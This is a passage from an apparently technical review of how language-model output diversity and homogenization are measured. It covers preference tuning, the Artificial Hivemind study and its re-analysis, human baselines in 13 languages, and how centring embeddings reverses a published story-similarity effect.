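Shypula and colleagues conclude that preference tuning raises this quality-weighted diversity, with an effect size of 2.76 for reinforcement learning over supervised fine-tuning. Their table of raw scores doesn't support this conclusion. The figures below are for models built on the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, averaged over their three kinds of prompt and rescaled to run from 0 to 100.

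| Model | Quality | Distance, ignoring quality | Distance, weighted by quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 32.9 | 71.7 | 9.3 |
| Tulu, supervised fine-tuning | 57.2 | 58.6 | 19.4 |
| Tulu, DPO | 88.4 | 31.6 | 19.2 |
| Tulu, reinforcement learning | 89.1 | 28.2 | 18.8 |
| Meta's own Instruct model | 28.6 | 51.0 | 4.0 |

Going from supervised fine-tuning to reinforcement learning halved the distance between stories. After weighting by quality, the supervised and preference-tuned models scored about the same, though at 70 billion parameters the supervised model scored slightly higher, 19.4 to 18.1.

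Meta's own preference-tuned model scored below the base model in both quality and quality-weighted diversity. A chat model is unlikely to write worse stories than its base model, so there may be a problem with the sampling or the scoring. Until someone explains the mismatch between the two tables, the story results support a tie at most.

The weighting also requires choosing how much quality should count. Because the distance between two stories is multiplied by both their ratings, doubling the quality of every story offsets a 75% drop in the distances between them. An editor looking for one excellent story might accept that tradeoff. Someone who wants a list of different premises to develop probably wouldn't, since a badly written story can still contain a new premise.

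### Asking whether a user would notice the difference

The story results also depend on how a language model measures similarity. The benchmark NoveltyBench (2025) instead uses a trained classifier to decide whether two answers are functionally equivalent, meaning that a user would gain nothing from seeing the second. The classifier sorts a model's answers into groups, and the score, Distinct-k, is the number of groups among k answers. This avoids the need to choose a cosine threshold, but it makes the score depend heavily on the classifier's accuracy. Khoriaty and colleagues note that this accuracy is 79%, and they doubt that agreement with the classifier's labels can validate another metric. Ten answers form 45 pairs, so at that rate the classifier would misjudge about nine of them.

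In *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026) argue that no single classifier can work for every task, because what counts as a meaningful difference depends on the request. They distinguish eight kinds of task. If only one answer is correct, the answers should not differ. A request to name any Spanish-speaking country calls for different countries, a mathematics problem for different strategies, and a story for different plots, settings or tones.

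To test this, they showed 22 people 105 pairs of answers by GPT-4o, with 15 pairs for each kind of task except mathematics. Half judged whether a user would find the two answers meaningfully different, and the other half received the definition for that kind of task. The two groups' majority votes correlated at 0.90, so people seem to apply something like the task-specific definitions without being told to.

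The table shows how well each metric correlated with the votes of the group that had no definitions. The last column gives the range over three language models that had the task's definition when they judged the pairs.

| Task | Vocabulary | Embeddings | Compression | NoveltyBench classifier | Judges with definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One correct answer | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.06 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
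| Several correct answers | 0.51 | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.13 | 1.00 |
| Random choice | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 1.00 |
| Open-ended problem or design | 0.46 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.83–1.00 |
| Encyclopedia question | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.76–0.87 |
| Creative writing | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.19 | 0.66 | 0.67–0.87 |
| Advice or opinion | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.51 | 1.00 |
| All | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.28 | 0.60 | 0.90–0.94 |

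The general metrics did worst on tasks with one correct answer. For example, "Mexico" and a full sentence explaining that Mexico is the largest Spanish-speaking country share few words but give the same answer. The NoveltyBench classifier did worst on questions with several correct answers, even though NoveltyBench includes such questions. Each task had only 15 pairs, so a few unusual pairs could change any of these figures a lot.

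The embeddings also did better than the comparison suggests. People could only answer "same" or "different", which limits the embeddings' correlation to about 0.87, as in Tevet and Berant's content test. The judges also gave yes-or-no answers, so their correlation could reach 1.00. For creative writing, where worries about collapse are greatest, embeddings had a higher correlation than two of the three judges. The case for task-specific judges is strongest for short factual answers.

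Jain and colleagues offer only preliminary evidence about training. Earlier work had shown that preference tuning makes a model's predictions of the next word, or piece of a word, more certain. In their own experiments, functional diversity didn't necessarily collapse as that certainty rose. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* similarly reports that supervised and reward-based tuning affect the diversity of next-word predictions and of whole outputs differently. A model's wording can be highly predictable while its ideas still vary, so next-word certainty is a poor measure of either kind of diversity.

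In their prompting tests, GPT-4o gave more functionally different answers to open-ended requests when they told it which kind of difference the task called for than when they only raised the temperature. A better prompt can therefore remove at least part of a tuned model's narrowness. For questions with one correct answer, raising the temperature or asking for diversity in general terms produced, on average, two different answers out of five. At least one of the two must be wrong, so a metric that rewards the difference is again counting invalid outputs as diversity.

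### A score without an encoder

The predictability measure that Khoriaty and colleagues tried on McDiv uses a base model, which they call the scoring model, to predict answers. Answers that repeat each other become easy to predict. The measure uses no embeddings, classifiers or judges.

The surprise of an answer, in bits per byte of text, is −log₂ of the probability that the scoring model gives it, divided by its length in bytes. Let h be the average surprise when the scoring model sees only the prompt and one answer, and let aₙ be the surprise of an answer when it has also seen the other n − 1, averaged over random orders. On its own, aₙ would be highest for random characters, which no amount of reading makes predictable. Khoriaty and colleagues therefore multiply it by a coherence term:

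D = C × aₙ, where C = 2^(−h)

In their test with Qwen2.5-3B as the scoring model, pure noise scored 0.05, near-copies of one answer 0.09, and coherent answers of three different kinds 0.19. But incoherent answers built from several templates scored higher still, at 0.29, so the coherence term only partly works as a quality filter. It measures whether text is plausible, so it can miss a plausible program that crashes.

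Khoriaty and colleagues then scored four successive versions of OLMo-2-7B, an openly released model, using ten answers per prompt. They cut the answers to each prompt to the same length.

| Version | General instructions (150 prompts) | NoveltyBench (39 prompts) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.481 | 0.481 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 0.329 | 0.369 |
| After DPO | 0.286 | 0.312 |
| After reinforcement learning on checkable answers | 0.281 | 0.303 |

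About three quarters of the total fall on the general instructions, and a little over 60% on the NoveltyBench prompts, came with supervised fine-tuning, before any preference tuning. Kirk and colleagues started from the supervised version, so their comparison couldn't have shown this first drop. Invalid outputs could explain this drop more easily than the rest of the fall, because the base model received the bare prompts without a chat format, and a base model may continue a prompt without answering it.

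A model's score can fall because its prose becomes plainer and more predictable, even if its answers don't repeat each other. If ten answers have nothing in common, reading the others doesn't help predict the next one, and aₙ equals h. At a surprise of 1 bit per byte, D is then 0.5 × 1 = 0.50. At half a bit per byte, it is 0.71 × 0.5 = 0.35. A change in style alone could therefore cause a drop as large as the one in the table. This is probably not the main explanation for OLMo. From the second answer onwards, the tuned versions had lower surprise than the base model, which suggests overlap between answers, and both n-grams and Sentence-BERT embeddings showed the same loss of diversity.

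The score needs no encoder, but Khoriaty and colleagues acknowledge that it has a similar limitation, because it misses any differences the scoring model can't detect.

### Separating the two causes

The results for code and stories show how the treatment of invalid outputs affects measured diversity when the representation stays fixed. For stories, with the same judge rating similarity, supervised fine-tuning is far more diverse than reinforcement learning when quality is ignored, but the two are level when quality counts. For code, Shypula and colleagues repeated their comparison using only valid programs, this time measuring the share of pairs that behave differently. The effect of reinforcement learning on behavioural diversity went from +2.49 to −3.12. Reinforcement learning made valid programs more repetitive, but it produced so many more of them that the number of distinct ones still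 rose.

The apparent contradiction between Kirk and colleagues and Shypula and colleagues comes mostly from invalid outputs. The two groups also studied different tasks and models, but the result changes sign within Shypula and colleagues' own data when invalid programs are filtered out. A better encoder wouldn't resolve the contradiction, because the embeddings and the behaviour labels agree once those programs are removed. Among valid programs, the effect on embedding diversity was −2.25.

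The representation has a separate effect, which is easiest to see when the treatment of quality stays the same. In the story results, reinforcement learning raised n-gram diversity, with an effect size of 3.60, while the judge's distances between the same stories fell sharply. The effect size is large only because n-gram scores hardly vary. For the eight-billion-parameter models, the score rose from 98.7 to 99.0 out of 100. Almost any set of long stories would score near the top, so n-gram scores couldn't have revealed a narrowing of themes.

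The valid programs are a clearer example. Reinforcement learning did not significantly change their n-grams or code structure, but more of them did the same thing. Comparing only their text would have missed this modest collapse in behaviour.

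## Many models answering the same open questions: the Artificial Hivemind result and its re-analysis

The studies of preference tuning looked at how much one model's answers vary. Switching from a repetitive model to another helps only if the other model gives different answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested more than 70 language models on open-ended requests and concluded that different models often produce strikingly similar answers. The paper won a best paper award at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences (NeurIPS, 2025).

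In September 2026, Schaeffer and colleagues published a re-analysis that reproduces one of the paper's main measurements but disputes what the evidence means. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* followed a month later and added human answers to the same prompts, which the other two papers lacked. All three used OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small as their main encoder, so their cosine similarities are on the same scale.

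### The original result

Jiang and colleagues took 37,426 short English requests from WildChat, a large collection of logged conversations with ChatGPT, and had GPT-4o pick out those with many valid answers. This left 26,070 requests, which they called Infinity-Chat. Their main experiment used 100 of these, which people had confirmed were open-ended. One was for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth, and another was for a short description of a line of iPhone cases.

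Each model answered every request 50 times at a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 0.9, so it chose each next word from the most likely ones that together held 90% of the probability. For each model and request, the researchers then averaged the cosine similarity over all pairs of answers. The average exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases and 0.9 in 44%. For comparison, randomly paired answers from the whole collection had a similarity between 0.1 and 0.2.

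"Artificial Hivemind" compared answers from 25 of the largest or strongest models. The average similarity between two models' answers to the same request ranged from 0.71 to 0.82 across pairs. Some of the overlap is visible without an encoder. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o used several of the same phrases to describe the iPhone cases, and two Qwen models gave exactly the same motto. The matching mottos are less surprising because both Qwen models come from the same developer.

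Jiang and colleagues also pooled the 1,250 answers to each request, took the 50 most similar to each other, and counted how many models had written them. The average was about eight. If every model had its own distinct way of answering, all 50 would come from one model. Schaeffer and colleagues calculated that a random draw of 50 answers would contain about 22 of the 25 models, so eight is closer to complete separation than to complete mixing. Nobody knows what the number would be for 25 independent human writers.

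The paper's best-known evidence is a two-dimensional plot of 1,250 metaphors about time. Jiang and colleagues reported that the metaphors "form just two primary clusters". Those in the larger cluster compared time to a river, and those in the smaller one compared it to a weaver.

### Two clusters or one dominant metaphor

Jiang and colleagues drew the picture using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the vectors vary most. A flat plot shows only the first two directions. When Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the procedure with 750 new answers from 15 mostly newer models, they saw about six groups for the topic of time and more than two for each of their other eleven topics. The first two directions held only 25–41% of the variance, depending on the topic and encoder, and it took 60 to 110 directions to reach 90%.

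They also obtained 2,150 answers about time from Jiang and colleagues. The answers came from 43 models, but not the 25 in the picture. Among them, the first two directions accounted for even less of the variance, 18–19%.

An invented example shows how such a plot can mislead. Suppose 80% of answers compare time to a river, ten other ideas account for 2% each, and every idea has its own vector at right angles to all the others. The first direction then separates the river from everything else and puts the ten other ideas at the same point. The second direction can separate some of the ten, but their differences are spread over nine directions, and the plot can show only one of those. The plot captures 55% of the variance, more than in any of the real cases, yet a reader could easily mistake the ten rare ideas for a single second cluster.

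Schaeffer and colleagues next looked for clusters in many more dimensions, using three methods. The first fits a mixture of round clusters and picks the number of clusters that best balances fit against complexity. The second, HDBSCAN, finds dense regions. The third links each answer to its 20 nearest neighbours and finds groups with few links between them. The table shows how many clusters each method found among the answers about time.

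| Method | New answers (750) | Original answers (2,150) | Original answers, samples of 750 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture model | 31 | 42 | 16–18 |
| HDBSCAN | 11 | 5 | 2–3 |
| Neighbour graph | 14 | 4 | 1–3 |

On the new answers, all three methods found far more than two clusters. On the original answers, the result depends on the sample size and the settings. With equal sample sizes, two of the three methods found about as many clusters as Jiang and colleagues reported, and on the full set some coarser settings gave exactly two. The mixture model never found close to two clusters, but Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that it can split real clusters into several. Clustering alone therefore doesn't show how many ideas the original answers contain.

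Labels work better here. Schaeffer and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 read the answers in batches and record every vehicle in each, which is the literary term for the thing a metaphor compares its subject to. The model added a new label whenever no existing one fitted, and a later pass merged duplicates. To check the labels, another instance of the same model labelled 100 random answers from each set without seeing the existing labels. The main vehicle it identified was among those already recorded for that answer in all 100 of the new answers and 96 of the original ones. Two instances of one model could make the same mistake, but it's easy to tell whether a sentence compares time to a river.

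| Vehicle | New answers, all | New answers with one metaphor | Original answers, all |
|---|---|---|---|
| River | 80.5% | 85.1% | 90.2% |
| Thief or pickpocket | 16.4% | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| Sculptor | 18.4% | 3.6% | 1.3% |
| Weaver or tapestry | 13.6% | 3.9% | 3.3% |
| Effective number of vehicles | 6.23 | 1.86 | 7.11 |

In the first and last columns, an answer with several metaphors counts once for each, so the shares overlap. Neither set has a second large cluster, and the weaver isn't even the second most common vehicle in either.

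This corrects the description but hardly makes the models look more creative. If anything, one metaphor in 90% of the answers is a more severe collapse than two sizeable clusters would be. Schaeffer and colleagues don't dispute that the answers are concentrated. They argue that how the answers are distributed matters for the remedy, because if models already produce other metaphors under the ordinary prompt, a better prompt could bring out more of them.

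Their own data give this argument only modest support. Of the 750 new answers, 132 listed several metaphors, and these came from five of the 15 models. Of the 37 vehicles, 26 appeared only in these lists. Counting only the answers that gave one metaphor lowers the effective number of vehicles from 6.23 to 1.86. The original set has a similar problem because one model answered with long brainstorming lists, and excluding that model lowers the effective number from 7.11 to 2.05. Schaeffer and colleagues didn't test whether each model has its own stock of alternatives.

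The labels also depend on how finely one divides ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues recorded each answer's vehicle and what the answer asserts about time. Among the new answers that use "river", they found 49 different assertions, with an effective number of about 15. For example, a river can be used to say that time carries everyone in one direction or that it wears away memories. A reader who cares more about the thought than the image could reasonably find these answers quite diverse.

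Some models converge at this finer level too. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) prints metaphors about time from ten versions of the open models OLMo 3 and Tulu, taken at different stages of training. All ten compare time to a river. The river carves something, such as canyons or the bedrock of memory, in all six OLMo answers, and it is always or constantly flowing in the three answers from the smaller Tulu model. The wording varies about as much as in the set of three river metaphors that scored as highly diverse on distinct-2.

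Jiang and colleagues had anticipated part of the criticism. They listed as limitations that the division into river and weaver may oversimplify creative expression, and that embedding similarity may not capture all the variation in the answers.

### What to compare a similarity of 0.8 with

Whether a similarity of 0.8 is high depends on the similarity one would expect without any collapse, which statisticians call a null. Jiang and colleagues used pairs of answers to different requests as their null, and Schaeffer and colleagues confirmed that these pairs have a median similarity of about 0.11. Only one such pair in 2,000 exceeds 0.8.

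However, such a pair might be a blurb for an invented religion and an explanation of what would happen if the air held twice as much oxygen. Two answers to the same request share a topic, much of their vocabulary and usually a format, so their similarity would be far above 0.11 even if two people with completely different ideas had written them.

Schaeffer and colleagues therefore proposed a stricter null, pairs of answers to the same request that express different ideas, such as a river metaphor and a thief metaphor. They built it in two ways from the answers that Jiang and colleagues had shared:

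- For 15 requests, Claude Fable 5 read 100 answers each and assigned every answer to one core idea. Pairs with different ideas had a median similarity of 0.703.
- For 50 requests, a clustering algorithm grouped the embeddings. Pairs from different clusters had a median similarity of 0.723.

The second method is partly circular because it uses the same vectors to define the groups and to measure the distance between them, but the two medians are reassuringly close.

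The next table shows how often pairs exceed the two thresholds that Jiang and colleagues used. Their figures come from a test of min-p sampling, which drops any word whose probability falls below a set fraction of the most likely word's. Its developers had presented min-p as a way to get more varied text.

| Pairs of answers | Above 0.7 | Above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Same request, all pairs (Jiang and colleagues) | 81% | 61.2% |
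| Same request, different ideas (labels) | 54% | 20% |
| Same request, different clusters | 61% | 32% |

More than half of the pairs with different ideas have a similarity above 0.7, so exceeding that threshold is weak evidence that two answers share an idea. The 0.8 threshold is more informative, since ordinary pairs exceed it 3.1 times as often as pairs with different ideas and 1.9 times as often as pairs from different clusters.

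What remains of the effect is still large. Let s be the share of ordinary pairs that express the same idea. Suppose that pairs with different ideas exceed 0.8 at the rate in the second row, 20%, and that pairs with the same idea always exceed it, which is the most they could do. The overall rate is then at most

s × 1 + (1 − s) × 0.20

For this to reach 0.612, s must be at least 0.52. With the 32% from the third row, s must be at least 0.43. So if the figures are comparable, two answers from the same model share an idea about half the time or more. This is a rough estimate, because Jiang and colleagues sampled different models with different settings from those used for the null. It also can't show whether two people's answers would share an idea less often.

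Another problem with fixed thresholds is that the similarity of different ideas depends heavily on the request. It ranged from 0.33 to 0.81 across the 15 labelled requests, so a threshold of 0.8 would be very strict for one request and too lenient for another.

Cosine similarity is also not very good at detecting shared ideas, even among answers to the same request. A pair of answers with the same idea had a higher similarity than a pair with different ideas about 73% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

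An average similarity can hide even more. One model might always express the same idea, in wordings loose enough that the average similarity is 0.80. Another might express one idea in 80% of its answers and a second idea in the other 20%, with a similarity of 0.85 between answers that share an idea and 0.70 between answers that don't. Two of its answers share an idea 68% of the time, so the average is

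0.68 × 0.85 + 0.32 × 0.70 ≈ 0.80

Only the second model ever produces a second idea, but the averages are the same. Schaeffer and colleagues measured an average of 0.805 within their 15 models, close to the original paper's result, so there is no sign that newer models have fixed the problem.

The stricter null also has a weakness. Schaeffer and colleagues measured it on models' answers, so it includes any style the models share. If all chatbots write metaphors in the same lyrical register, their answers will be more similar even when the ideas differ, and subtracting the null will hide a real form of homogenization. Style seems to add almost nothing to similarity when the topics differ, since answers to different requests were about as similar within a model (0.111) as between models (0.109). It could still matter within a topic, but settling this would require human answers.

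### A prompt that moved the vectors more than the ideas

Jiang and colleagues concluded from the min-p test that model developers need to address the problem in training, partly because users shouldn't have to find the right sampling method. Schaeffer and colleagues object that the test shows little, because human raters in the min-p developers' own studies didn't find min-p output more diverse than output from ordinary sampling. They also point out that Jiang and colleagues never tried a different prompt.

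They tried five prompts on the same 12 topics and 15 models as before. One added the word "creative", and another included an instruction to avoid whatever metaphor most language models would choose. The most effective one began, "You are a poet known for startling, unexpected imagery that avoids clichés." The table compares it with the plain prompt, averaging over the topics and pooling all models' answers.

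| Measure | Plain prompt | Poet prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Effective rank of the embeddings | 43.7 | 120.2 |
| Mean pairwise distance | 0.341 | 0.443 |
| Share of the most common idea (classified answers) | 48% | 34% |
| Effective number of ideas | 3.34 | 3.99 |

With the poet prompt, effective rank almost tripled and mean pairwise distance rose by 30%. The effective number of ideas rose by about a fifth, but this varied so much between topics that it could easily be chance. Effective rank counts directions of variation, and new vocabulary or sentence structure can add directions without adding ideas. Someone who had only the embeddings might therefore have concluded that the prompt produced nearly three times as many ideas.

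The idea count has the opposite weakness, since it can miss new ideas. Claude Fable 5 labelled 100 answers per topic and prompt, and Schaeffer and colleagues kept only ideas that occurred at least ten times. Suppose 60 answers are split evenly over six ideas and the other 40 each have a different idea. The effective number of ideas is 6 if only the kept ideas are counted and 25 if all are. Under the plain prompt, 20% of answers fitted none of the kept ideas, compared with 39–45% under the two labelled rewordings. Some of these answers may contain the rare ideas that the rewordings were meant to bring out. Schaeffer and colleagues say that their method can't distinguish many new ideas with few answers each from unclassifiable variation, and they claim only that the rewordings raise embedding diversity and make the most common idea less dominant.

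The prompts also did little to make the models differ from each other. Schaeffer and colleagues averaged each model's embeddings and measured the distances between these averages. Under four of the five new prompts, including the poet prompt, the models were slightly closer together than under the plain one. The poet prompt raised the effective rank of the averages by 26%, so the models differed in more directions even though they were no farther apart. Such a prompt may help a user who wants variety from one model if the quality holds up, which Schaeffer and colleagues didn't measure. It does less to reduce the tendencies that many models share.

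Little changed when Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the analysis with a different encoder, Google's EmbeddingGemma. Variance was still spread gradually over many directions, and the poet prompt again had the largest effect, both within models and on the pooled answers. Average similarity within models was 0.831 with EmbeddingGemma and 0.805 with the first encoder, although the two scales aren't directly comparable. Both encoders are general-purpose, so they may well miss the same differences between texts. The descriptions did change when the researchers replaced vectors with labels. Two clusters of metaphors became one dominant metaphor with many rare ones, and a near tripling of diversity became a small and uncertain increase.

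### Human answers in 13 languages

People have compared time to a river since at least the Greek philosopher Heraclitus. Models that keep using this metaphor may have collapsed, or they may be reproducing what people write. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to find out by collecting human answers to three prompts, but they discarded the data because they suspected that language models had written most of the paid participants' answers.

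*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* got around this by using OpenAssistant2, an existing collection for which volunteers wrote both requests and replies. The researchers chose 30 prompts in each of 13 languages, all with at least three human replies. They collected 50 answers to every prompt from each of 23 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The table compares the average similarity of two answers from the same model with that of two answers from different people. The rows labelled "first 500 characters" use shortened texts, and the gaps were calculated from unrounded values.

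| Measure of similarity | Same model | Different people | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-embedding-3-small | 0.857 | 0.657 | 0.200 |
| Qwen3-Embedding | 0.866 | 0.666 | 0.200 |
| BGE-M3 | 0.870 | 0.727 | 0.143 |
| BGE-M3, first 500 characters | 0.857 | 0.723 | 0.134 |
| Shared runs of four characters | 0.275 | 0.133 | 0.141 |
| Shared runs of four characters, first 500 characters | 0.268 | 0.130 | 0.138 |

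The gap was positive in every language on all of these measures. The character measure is the most useful check because it uses no trained network, so it can't share a bias with the encoders. With the main encoder, the gap was 0.251 in English and ranged from 0.076 in Basque to 0.270 in Russian. The order of the languages is less certain. The encoders gave fairly similar orders, but the character measure gave quite a different one, although Basque was still last.

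Length could explain part of the gap, since the models' answers were about four times as long as the human ones. Repeating two of the measurements on only the first 500 characters of each answer barely changed the gap. But this controls for length only partly, because the cut shortened 80% of the models' answers and only 38% of the human ones. The comparison is therefore mostly between the openings of long answers and complete short ones, and the models' openings may be more alike than the rest of their answers.

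The comparison also sets one model against several people. The researchers defend this on the grounds that people normally hear from many different humans but may all consult the same model. That's a fair reason if the concern is what happens to a society that relies on one model. It's less suited to the claim that different models think alike, for which the natural comparison is different models against different people. The average similarity between different models was 0.750, so the gap of 0.200 splits into two parts:

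- 0.857 − 0.750 = 0.107 is the difference between asking one model twice and asking two models.
- 0.750 − 0.657 = 0.093 is the difference between asking two models and asking two people.

Using different models thus closes about half the gap in variety between a single model and people. The second part, the gap that remains, is the better measure of a hivemind. It was positive in 12 of the 13 languages; the exception was Basque, where people's answers were more alike than those of different models. The researchers calculated it only with their main encoder and only on full-length answers, so the checks in the table don't cover it.

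Bad output can also make a model look diverse, as it did with broken programs. The smallest Gemma models looked very diverse in Japanese and Basque, but when the researchers read the answers, they found incoherent strings of characters. The better a model could translate into a language, the more similar its answers in that language were to one another, relative to how similar people's answers were. This association held after the researchers excluded cases where a model often answered in the wrong language, so incoherent output probably doesn't fully explain it. They describe a tradeoff between performance and diversity, though they found only a correlation.

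These results supply much of the human baseline that Schaeffer and colleagues asked for. They make it hard to argue that models are only as repetitive as people, at least for the open-weight models in the study. They are less informative about the size of the difference, because three replies per prompt is a small sample and the answers of five Qwen models included their reasoning text as well as the reply. The prompts also differ from those in Infinity-Chat, and the study includes none of the widely used closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

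Across studies using the same encoder, two people's answers to one prompt had an average similarity of 0.657, while models' answers expressing different ideas had a median of 0.70 to 0.72. If these numbers were comparable, they would suggest that models expressing different ideas still write more alike than two people chosen at random, and that the stricter null contains some shared style. But the studies differ in prompts, languages and lengths, any of which could produce a gap of 0.05.

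Other work with human answers supports this finding. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026), a study of how models judge legal questions, cites an experiment by Wenger and Kenett that used standard creativity tests. It found that language models' responses were substantially more similar to one another than people's were, even after controlling for how the responses were structured.

None of these comparisons counts ideas, so they can't show whether people would choose the river less often than the models did. Finding out would take human metaphors for time, labelled the same way as the models' answers, with safeguards to make sure people wrote them.

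## Stories written with AI ideas: an effect that reverses when embeddings are centred

Stories written with a language model's help may pick up some of the sameness of the model's answers. Doshi and Hauser (2024) ran the best-known experiment on this in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*. They asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story, suitable for teenagers and young adults, about an adventure at sea, in the jungle or on another planet. A random third of the writers worked alone, another third could ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence story idea, and the rest could ask for up to five. Nobody could copy and paste the ideas. Almost nine in ten of the writers who could ask for an idea did so.

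Another 600 people then rated the stories without knowing who had been offered ideas. Novelty ratings were 5.4% higher for writers offered one idea than for those working alone, and 8.1% higher for writers offered five. Usefulness ratings, which measured how suitable and publishable a story was, were 3.7% and 9.0% higher, respectively. The gains went mostly to writers who had done badly on a word-association test of creativity.

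Doshi and Hauser measured similarity by taking the cosine between each story's OpenAI embedding and the average embedding of all other stories in the same condition, then multiplying it by 100. The score rose by 0.87 points when one AI idea was available and by 0.72 when five were. Each increase is about a tenth of the 8.1-point range of scores among people working alone.

Stories can be rated as more novel and still be more similar to one another, because each rater saw only six stories and could not notice a plot that recurred across a hundred. The similarity probably comes from the AI ideas themselves. Stories by people offered AI ideas had an average cosine similarity of about 0.87 with an AI idea, usually the first one the writer had seen. For people working alone, the average similarity between their stories and a random AI idea on the same topic was 0.83.

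### The same stories through three other encoders

Two years later, Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, encoded the 293 stories again with three encoders. Two of them, mpnet and BGE, had been trained to place sentences with similar meanings close together. The third, DeBERTa, is a general language model without such training.

They first used the vectors unchanged. Then they centred them by subtracting the pooled mean (the average of all the stories' vectors) from each one, and rescaled the results to length 1. The table shows the effect of being offered one AI idea, in standard deviations of the human-only condition. A positive number means the AI-assisted stories were more alike.

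| Measure | Encoder | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine with the average of the others, as published | OpenAI | 0.56 |
| Cosine with the average of the others, raw | All three | 0.29 to 0.50 |
| Mean pairwise cosine, raw | All three | 0.58 to 1.03 |
| Mean pairwise cosine, centred and rescaled | BGE | −0.39 |
| Mean pairwise cosine, centred and rescaled | DeBERTa | −0.30 |
| Mean pairwise cosine, centred and rescaled | mpnet | −0.23 |

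Switching between these encoders doesn't change the direction of the result, but centring the embeddings, a routine processing step, reverses it under all of them.

The pairwise effects are about twice as large as the effects on the published measure, mostly because of how the two measures are calculated. Let c be the mean pairwise cosine in a condition. For vectors of length 1, the average vector has length about √c, so the mean cosine with that average is about c/√c = √c. A small increase Δ in c raises √c by Δ/(2√c). Dividing by √c also changes the standard deviation of the scores from σ to σ/√c. The effect in standard deviations is therefore Δ/(2σ), half the Δ/σ that the pairwise measure gives. Two papers could report effects that differ by a factor of two from the same stories and encoder.

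### A component that all texts share

Centring is meant to correct anisotropy, the tendency of embeddings to cluster in a narrow cone instead of spreading in all directions. These vectors have a large component in common, so even unrelated texts have a high cosine. Among random pairs of Reddit comments, Liu and Shu measured an average cosine of 0.924 with DeBERTa, 0.520 with BGE and 0.111 with mpnet. If the common component grows with something other than meaning, such as text length, the cosine will change too.

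A two-dimensional example shows how this can mislead. Group A contains two texts with vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1), and group B contains two with vectors (3, 1) and (3, 0). These vectors have not been scaled to length 1. The first coordinate is the common component, which is larger in A, perhaps because its texts are longer. The raw cosines are

A: (100 − 1) ÷ 101 = 0.98

B: 9 ÷ (√10 × 3) = 0.95

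so A looks more homogeneous. The pooled mean of the four vectors is (6.5, 0.25). Subtracting it leaves (3.5, 0.75) and (3.5, −1.25) for A, and (−3.5, 0.75) and (−3.5, −0.25) for B. The cosines are now 0.85 for A and 0.96 for B, and the order has flipped.

If the first coordinate reflects only length, the centred order is correct. A's texts differ by 2 in the other coordinate and B's by only 1, but A's large common component hid this in the raw cosine. The same numbers could also arise if the first coordinate reflected something a reader cares about, such as how closely a story follows a standard adventure plot. A's texts would then have more in common, and the raw order would be defensible.

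The flip also depends on the order of the steps. Scaling the four vectors to length 1 before subtracting their mean, as Liu and Shu did with their embeddings, gives centred cosines of −0.86 for A and −1.00 for B, so A stays the more homogeneous group. The reversal for the stories must therefore have another cause.

### How much length alone can do

A problem with an earlier study by Liu led Liu and Shu to the stories. That study used DeBERTa to compare comments on two Reddit forums, r/AskConservatives and r/AskALiberal, and found that conservatives' comments became more alike after December 2022, just after ChatGPT's release, while liberals' comments changed far less. But the conservatives' comments had also shrunk, from an average of 109 words in 2019 to 61 in 2022, and then stopped shrinking. DeBERTa similarity fell and levelled off with length. The statistical model projected the earlier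 fall into the later period, so the levelling off appeared as a rise.

In one of several checks on this explanation, 20,000 long comments were cut to their first 10, 20, 40, 80 and 150 words, which changes the length while keeping the authors and topics the same. Similarity measured with DeBERTa rose from 0.904 at 10 words to 0.968 at 150, eight times the rise the original study reported for conservatives. With BGE it rose from 0.452 to 0.612, so training a model for sentence similarity doesn't guarantee protection against the effect of length. With mpnet it stayed between 0.125 and 0.151.

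They made a placebo by replacing every comment with a random one of similar length, from any forum, period or political side. The placebo reproduced 81% of the difference between conservatives and liberals. They also ran a simulation that drew every comment from one fixed pool and cut it to a length typical of its group and month. This reproduced 78% of the difference. When they compared only comments of similar length, without centring, the difference was no longer statistically significant under any encoder.

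On two technical sites in the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange, Super User and Unix & Linux, answers instead grew longer after ChatGPT's release. DeBERTa similarity jumped by about 1.6 standard deviations on both sites. The placebo jumped by 1.9 and 2.1 standard deviations, respectively, so the change in length more than accounts for the apparent homogenization.

Their finding that a single direction in the embedding space accounted for 99.9% of average DeBERTa similarity on Reddit is weaker evidence against DeBERTa than it looks. The figure was also 94.4% with mpnet, which handles text length well. The mean pairwise cosine is nearly the squared length of a group's average vector, and in a large mixed collection that average will mostly lie along one direction whatever the encoder. The stronger evidence is that this direction's contribution closely followed comment length from month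 to month, with correlations of 0.78 for DeBERTa and 0.88 for BGE.

Liu and Shu then coded 31 studies that measure homogenization or diversity with embeddings, and rated how exposed each was to this problem.

| Design | Studies | Medium exposure or higher |
|---|---|---|
| Groups compared at one time | 19 | 4 |
| Periods compared | 12 | 6 |

All four exposed studies in the first row used either a language model without similarity training or an encoder that was hard to classify. Among the studies that compared periods, five of the six exposed ones used well-behaved encoders, including one on how models' answers changed between releases. The researchers rated the studies by their own judgement, and only on whether the conditions for an error are present. Doshi and Hauser's experiment got a low rating because it randomly assigned writers to experimental conditions and used an encoder trained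 for similarity.

### Whether the centred result deserves more trust

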